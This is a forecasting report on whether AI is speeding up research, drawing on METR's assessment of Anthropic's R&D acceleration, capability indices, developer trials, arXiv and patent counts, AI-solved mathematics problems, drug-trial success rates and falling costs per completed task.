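The weakest assumption is that the new code is as good as the old. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt it. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. Given that increase, researchers' output rises by only 1.8 to 2.1 times in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Engineers also ask agents for things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as diagrams of a project's task dependencies, and some may spend more time on code because it has become fun.

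Kwa still thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, and he considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate, although others at METR disagree. He assumes that AI helps only with code, so his estimate is too low if AI also helps with other work. Under Greenblatt's rule, 2.5 times the output from each researcher would speed up research as a whole by about 1.7 times. Much of the apparent conflict between "eight times" and "less than double" arises because the first figure describes code and the second describes research.

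### Capability gained per year

To measure research output more directly, forecasters can look at how fast the models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score. It relies on item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. In a common form of the method, a model of capability *C* gets this share of a benchmark of difficulty *D* right:

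1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Once *C* is far above *D*, the model gets nearly everything right and further improvement barely raises its score, so the index needs a supply of harder tests. Index points also have no fixed economic value, so a model that gains 20 points won't necessarily do twice as much useful work as one that gains 10.

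According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic has its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link it to the public index, so their scores are not directly comparable. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

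METR used this version of the index when it investigated Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the results, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November.

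| | Growth in capability since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for doubts about the method. The range in the third row accounts for some of those doubts, and its lower end shows hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other developers tune their models more closely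 to benchmarks. The industry-wide figure matters more than one company's for judging whether AI will transform the economy.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", where a test can check the answer, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

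METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Kwa's central estimate and Greenblatt's rule also give this figure for research at Anthropic. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations use guessed inputs and data from the same company. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

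### Other explanations for the acceleration

Capability has accelerated before without AI systems doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the public index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and again attributed it to reasoning models. One new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress. METR's baseline starts at about the time of that change, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one, but another such discovery could explain some of it.

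A larger model could also cause a jump in scores without any automation of research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in early 2026. It suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case scores might return to slower growth with later models. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

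Released models alone provide less evidence of a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that their results could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) He argues that scores from unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If he is right, the best evidence of acceleration comes from models that nobody outside the company can test.

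The public also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the analysis behind that conclusion was also removed. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

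Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed several reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. This makes the 1.9 figure stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, but weaker than a figure that a second group could reproduce.

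### Self-reports and trials

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to doubt staff surveys about AI's effect on productivity.

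Anthropic has relied on such surveys. In March 2026, its staff's median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by four. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, takes this literally to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that AI helps that much. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

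METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In a survey, 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit. As AI becomes more useful, it becomes harder to recruit a comparison group that will work without it.

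### Tests that favour checkable work

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It doesn't rely on people's opinions. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

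METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. One possible bias that could also change the trend remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

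As models improve, fewer tests remain hard enough to measure them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and a test needs an answer that someone can check. A decision about which idea deserves a month of computing power can't be checked quickly, if at all. Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking research ideas. If that work is the bottleneck, benchmark scores could rise sharply while research speeds up only modestly.

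### Reasons to overstate and to understate

AI companies that want to sell shares benefit from stories of rapid progress. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published unaudited figures on code days after it filed to go public. In them, Anthropic claimed that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also has a reason to report slow progress, because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

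Anthropic reported getting closer to that threshold during 2026. In April, it described the acceleration from AI as "well short" of a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By early November, the company had warned in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

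METR also saw the private version of the August report. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

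These opposing incentives act on different figures, so they don't cancel out. No safety rule depends on lines of code, so companies have an incentive to report a large number. The overall pace of research has a threshold at two, so they have an incentive to report a figure just below it. A forecaster should distrust both figures and give more weight to one that goes against the company's interest on that measure.

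### Readings that would count by 2029

A single jump in progress would at first look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose Mythos Preview packed eight months of progress into two, and growth then returned to the old rate. The company would have gained six months. Measured over one year, growth would appear to be 1.5 times the old rate, which is the bottom of METR's confidence interval. Over two years it would appear to be 1.25 times, and over three years about 1.17. If AI is speeding up the research, the ratio should stay near 1.9 or rise. The two explanations should be fairly easy to tell apart by the end of 2027, provided that the tests can still measure progress.

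The most useful single measure would be how fast the capability of all leading developers' released models grows, since outsiders can test those models. One might give a probability of 0.5 if AI is transformative, and 0.2 if it isn't, that this growth from October 2025 to the end of 2028 will be at least 1.8 times as fast as in METR's baseline period. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5. Someone who initially thought there was a 40% chance that AI is transformative would move to about 63% if growth was that fast and 29% if it wasn't. The ratio isn't higher because AI could become very good at tasks whose results can be checked and still change the economy slowly.

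| Measure | For transformation | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability, all developers | Stays near twice the old rate without faster growth in computing power | Returns to the old rate |
| Work that agents finish unaided | Week-long projects, including the choice of what to study | Long tasks still need frequent help |
| Number of researchers | Companies need fewer people for the same pace of progress | Companies still need more people to keep up the pace |
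| Agent spending and code volume | Little, if they rise | They keep multiplying while capability grows no faster |

The last row would be the strongest evidence against a research feedback loop, because it would mean that companies were using far more automated research without making more progress. The share of code that AI writes is now of little use as an indicator, since it had already passed 80% at Anthropic by mid-2026.

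These readings don't settle whether AI shares are overpriced. If research speeds up at a similar pace at every developer, each new model goes out of date sooner and has less time to earn back its cost. If it speeds up much more at one company than at its rivals, that company's lead may grow, and the small chance of dominance that Furman mentioned becomes more valuable. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers would be evidence of such a lead if the gap reflected research speed, but the explanations METR offers for the gap concern how well the scores measure the models.

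The companies will largely determine whether anyone can take these measurements in 2029. OpenAI says it will keep publishing its own, and argues that the law should require all leading developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power, in confidence and release industry totals. The totals would give less detail about each company, but the series would continue even if one company stopped publishing.

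## Papers, patents and research productivity

If AI speeds up research only at AI companies, it will change the rest of the economy slowly. Chip factories, drug companies and universities would also have to get more progress out of each unit of research effort. Economists call that ratio research productivity, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure it with a simple identity:

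growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it also counts money spent on equipment or software.

### Why steady progress has needed more researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. The industry kept this up for decades, but it came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its old level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, gives the decline as 6.8% a year, a rate that halves research productivity every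 ten years.

The decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the count on a chip with a few thousand transistors adds a few thousand more, while doubling it on a modern chip adds billions, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher has soared. Economists prefer percentages because they also measure growth in living standards that way. The finding means that steady percentage growth takes more and more research effort, not that researchers have become less able. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same pattern outside the United States.

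Suppose an industry's research productivity has been falling by 6.8% a year, a trend that would leave it 18% lower after three more years. If AI only stopped the decline, research productivity would end up about 23% above the trend, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. If AI doubled research productivity, people would notice, because the industry would make the same progress for half the money.

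The calculation must also include spending on AI. A laboratory that employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and spends nothing else, has 100 effective researchers. If it starts spending $20 million a year on AI, it has 200, and must make progress twice as fast to keep its research productivity constant. Doubling the discovery rate by doubling the budget would therefore not reverse the decline in research productivity.

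### More papers

Counting papers is much easier than measuring progress. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. At the earlier growth rate, the 2026 figure would have been about 24,700.

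arXiv's staff did not treat this as a burst of discovery. From 1 October, they limited each submitter to two submissions a month, calling the limit a stopgap. They complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of dense papers written by AI, and of researchers who slice one study into several articles, according to Gault (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was sending in many of the poor papers. Yet Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Either the most prolific submitters were not the main source of growth, or some of them had co-authors submit for them.

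Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers have for moderating it, when someone working with AI agents might now get from a question to a result in days. The cap also makes arXiv's totals less reliable for forecasting, because from October 2026 onwards they partly reflect the new rule.

Even without a cap, paper counts would be a weak indicator, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not it helps researchers make discoveries. Suppose the probability that arXiv receives 50,000 submissions in some month before 2028 is 0.9 if AI is transformative and 0.85 if it is only a good writing assistant. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance that AI is transformative would raise that to 41% after seeing such a month.

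### How much more each scientist writes

Some researchers track individual scientists to try to separate the effect of AI from the general growth in papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise the vocabulary of AI-written abstracts, treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use, and compared these adopters with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% higher on SSRN (mainly social science). The gains were largest, up to 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the help was with writing in English.

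Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method can show a gain where there is none. For example, a researcher might post two papers a month on average, while a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain any flagged papers, so it averages only 1.4 papers. Later months average two, so output appears to rise by 43% even though the researcher's underlying rate has not changed.

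They then tried this on real data. They reproduced the original arXiv analysis and found a rise of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data" or "paper", the rise was about 45%.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepted that the bias was real but argued that it was too small to explain the whole arXiv gain. The paper re-estimated the gain using methods that remove the bias or allow for it.

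| Method | Estimated rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 36% |
| Rise beyond what random flags at the same rate produce | 13–20% |
| Same authors in early 2022 and early 2024 | 17–25% |
| Comparison group that includes future adopters | 7% |

The third method has no comparison group, so it may pick up growth that had nothing to do with AI. The last one probably understates the gain, because future adopters' output also rises once they adopt. A gain of roughly 7–25% seems reasonable for the tools of 2023 and early 2024, though neither side claims to have shown that AI caused it. Today's agents can do much more, but newer data may be harder to interpret because researchers are running out of non-users to compare AI users with, as in METR's trials with programmers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers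 in December 2025 contained AI-assisted text.

### Quality and range

Extra papers count as progress only if they are worth reading. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Polished writing used to be a weak sign of careful work, but editors can no longer rely on it.

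Authors who cite papers that don't exist, a typical AI error, have also become much more prolific. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares their output in 2025 with that before 2023. Relative to similar authors, their output rose 1.93-fold on arXiv and 3.13-fold on SSRN. Some of that rise may reflect the same kind of bias that Renault and colleagues identified, since an author who writes more papers has more chances to include a false reference. The rise is also weak evidence of scientific progress, because these authors evidently don't check their references.

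Whether AI narrows the range of science is less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to place papers from six natural sciences in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together. Batches of papers that used AI methods covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers, and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

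These results mostly concern the use of older machine learning to analyse data. The 4.63% narrowing describes how AI papers differ from the rest. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the 41.3 million in the sample, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by that much.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured vocabulary, structure, topics and collaboration in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, looking for a break in the trends after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. About 1,070 of 14,484 common words changed in frequency, with "underscore" rising and "good" falling. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it had been shrinking since long before 2022, as researchers converged on deep learning. Topic diversity seemed to fall sharply in the biomedical sciences, but most of the drop disappeared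 once the team removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

Most trends continued even though scientists had adopted AI very widely, which is mild evidence that AI had not transformed science by the end of 2025. But the data describe the text of papers, and a paper with an important discovery can have the same length, structure and vocabulary as a trivial one. The data also end before the major mathematical results of 2026.

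### Patents arrive late

A patent should be better evidence than a paper, because an examiner has to judge that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. But patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and a decision in the United States typically takes more than two years. If a company first files in January 2027, the application would generally become public in July 2028, and the company might get its patent in 2029. Applications first filed after June 2028 will mostly still be secret at the end of 2029. Later signs of value, such as citations by other inventors and whether the owner pays renewal fees, take even longer to appear.

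Patent offices count applications as they arrive and release the totals before the contents. But the totals are easy to inflate. Much of the cost of an application used to be the attorney's time, and AI can now draft the description and claims for very little, so a company can file several applications where it would once have filed one. Counts of inventions filed in several countries are harder to inflate because the applicant has to pay fees, and often translators, in each country.

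The World Intellectual Property Organization's figures for 2024 provide a baseline. Patent applications worldwide rose by 4.9% to about 3.7 million, while applications through its international system, which companies use to seek protection in many countries, rose by only 0.5%. Neither increase was close to arXiv's later surge, though in 2024 AI agents couldn't yet do much research. If total applications rise sharply and international ones don't, the most likely reason will be that applications have become cheaper to draft. Patent records don't show how much AI contributed to an invention, because American courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor.

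*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Economists cited the paper widely, but in 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data. A forecaster should wait for a second group to reproduce figures like these before relying on them.

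### Problems chosen in advance

Companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the ones they don't. A list of problems that someone else chose in advance avoids this bias. In 2000, for example, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

AI then solved two more Clay problems within three months. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is not on the Clay list. It implies that computers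 can't improve on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems without enormous amounts of computation.

These proofs are real research of the highest difficulty, but their implications for research productivity are harder to judge because the effort behind them is unclear. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. A calculation of research productivity would have to include the cost of that work and the human effort involved, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Companies also tend to keep their methods private. Scientific American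 notes that more than a year passed between Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof, an earlier AI system for mathematics, and the publication of its methods in a journal.

The wording of a problem also matters. OpenAI's solution includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the Clay rules allow. Many mathematicians were more interested in the case with no outside force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that case on 20 November. Two forecasters who had written "AI solves Navier–Stokes" without specifying the case could have disagreed for ten weeks about which of them was right.

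### Why a quick check matters so much

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a finished proof. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every logical step. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Among 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.999^10,000

which is more than 99.99%. About ten attempts will be right, and the checker can pick them out at little cost. Real agents share their work, so this is only a sketch, but it explains how a model that is usually wrong can still be extremely useful.

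If the 10,000 attempts are ideas for drugs, about ten are still good, but finding them requires making the molecules and testing them, eventually in people. Testing is the bottleneck, so a model that produces ideas faster barely helps. To raise research productivity, it would have to produce better ideas, so that fewer tests fail.

The proofs are therefore good evidence about fields where results are easy to check, including much of software, but weaker evidence about biology, materials or management. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes a belief in the AI industry that theorem-proving is an essential step towards more general reasoning. If that is right, success in mathematics should spread over the next few years to fields where checking is slower. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable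 answers and on open-ended ones. Experimental results from 2027 to 2029 should help to decide between these views.

### Is a solved problem still a sign of progress?

Some leading mathematicians think that counting AI proofs is a poor way to measure progress in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they almost always had to invent new methods, which others then studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that the ideas in the proofs will never be used.

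In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the letter's ranking of goals. Gowers, a Fields medallist, leans towards seeking understanding in order to solve problems, but doesn't think mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand are wrong. Gowers's research group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without those insights, which has removed one of the main reasons for the group's work.

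In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the matter, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Nguyen says mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and could use machine-checked ones in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what the institutions rewarded.

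For forecasting, the medallists have a strong point even if Gowers is right about the purpose of mathematics. A solved problem used to imply a new method that others could use. That inference is weaker when a machine solves the problem, but it still has some force. The paper in which Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), and mathematicians can read it. How often other people use the methods in the proofs to do something new would be a better indicator than the number of solved problems.

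A research advance may not produce economic value. OpenAI also published an algorithm that multiplies large whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had long thought possible, but an improvement this small may not make any computer noticeably faster.

### Drugs and chips

Drug trials are slow, but they are hard to fake and have a well-documented baseline. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, phase 2 whether it seems to work, and phase 3 whether it works in a large group of patients. The trade group BIO and its partners analyzed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% of candidates moved on from phase 1, 29% from phase 2 and 58% from phase 3, and that regulators approved 91% of the rest. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of about 8%.

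*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers trial results up to the end of 2023 for molecules that AI had helped to discover. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, which suggests that AI is good at finding molecules with acceptable safety. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. That is above the 29% baseline, but if AI made no difference, four or more successes in ten would still happen about a third of the time. The baseline also comes from a different analysis, which may define success slightly differently.

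A larger sample would be much more informative. If 20 of 40 AI-discovered candidates passed phase 2, the probability of a result at least that good would be below 1% if the true pass rate were 29%. Raising the phase 2 rate from 29% to 50% would also lift the overall success rate from about 8% to 14%, so about 40% fewer candidates would have to enter trials for each approved drug. Phase 2 usually takes two or three years, so trials starting by early 2027 could produce results in time, but a molecule that AI designs in 2027 will almost certainly not reach the market by 2029.

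Chips allow the most direct test of the formula, because listed chip makers publish their research spending and engineers can measure the density and energy use of the products. If performance per watt improved twice as fast as before while research spending rose no faster than wages, research productivity would have doubled. But demand for AI has given these companies a great deal of money to spend on research, so faster progress alone might only reflect a larger budget. The equivalent test for materials is how many new substances laboratories have made, not just predicted, and found to be better than existing ones, per dollar of research.

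One might judge the chances of some possible results by the end of 2029 like this:

| Result | Probability if transformative | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications worldwide 30% above 2024 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Half of at least 40 AI-discovered drugs pass phase 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| AI solves 3 of 10 experimental problems that independent scientists listed in 2026, and other laboratories confirm the results | 0.4 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
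| Research productivity doubles at two large chip makers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |

Someone who starts at 40% would move to 77% if research productivity doubled at the chip makers, but only down to about 34% if it didn't. Research in factories and clinics may take longer than three years to speed up, so the absence of these results in 2029 would be much weaker evidence than their presence. The results would reveal little about the price of AI shares, since the profits from a better drug go mainly to the company that owns it.

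## The price of cognitive work

Prices can respond much sooner than patents or drug trials. If AI can do a translator's or a programmer's job, buyers should soon pay less for that work. Sellers also publish many of their prices. People often confuse three prices. AI companies charge by the token. Buyers care about the cost per completed task, which is what they pay to get one task done to a fixed standard, including failed attempts. People who do similar work set their own rates, which may not fall when AI gets cheaper.

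### From tokens to finished tasks

A simple formula links token prices to task costs:

cost per completed task = token price × tokens used ÷ success rate

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 0.2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $2 and the buyer needs two attempts on average, so a completed task costs $4. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens, but uses 0.6 million per attempt because it reasons for longer, and succeeds 80% of the time. An attempt now costs $1.20 and a completed task costs $1.50 on average. The token price has fallen by 80%, but the cost of a completed task has fallen by only 62.5%.

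The formula assumes that buyers can spot a failure for free. If checking each attempt takes $20 of a person's time, the costs become $44 and $26.50, a fall of about 40%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the higher success rate, so cheaper tokens hardly matter for work that people must check.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model can't do the task, the success rate is zero and no number of attempts will help. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six leading models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

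List prices are a poor guide even to the cost of one attempt. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues that compared list prices with actual costs in 336 cases. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list price cost more. A likely reason is that models differ in how many hidden tokens they use before answering.

Developers also calculate their published costs in different ways. *h1* (2026) compares AI systems that prove theorems from the same set of competition problems. One developer reports the total cost of a run. Another first reported the cost per solved problem, then published a figure that excludes all attempts made before the developer corrected some of the problem statements.

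### Research physics for under $3

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. The agents could search the web and write programs, and each had one attempt at each problem.

| Agent | Problems solved | Tokens used (millions) | Average price per million tokens | Cost per solved problem |
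|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | $3.11 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | $1.14 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | $0.16 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $0.04 | $1.39 |

Astra's tokens cost about 85 times as much as DeepSeek's, but Astra cost only 1.7 times as much per solved problem. Opus's tokens were cheaper than Astra's, but it used nearly six times as many, so it cost more than twice as much per solved problem. DeepSeek cost the least of the three per solved problem. Astra solved every problem that DeepSeek did and 22 more, and a buyer who needed those 22 might have paid for repeated DeepSeek attempts without getting correct answers.

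If a day of an expert's time costs $800, Astra did the same calculations for about 0.3% of the price. A physics department would save much less than 99.7%, because someone still has to find a question worth asking, turn it into an exact calculation and check the answer. Checking was hard even for the experts who wrote the problems. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

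### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over the past three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

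The rate at which costs fell ranged from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. It also slowed with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reached a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from March 2025, found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so any single figure leaves out a lot of variation.

Studies of token prices across the whole market show slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and fitted this equation:

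log(price) = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

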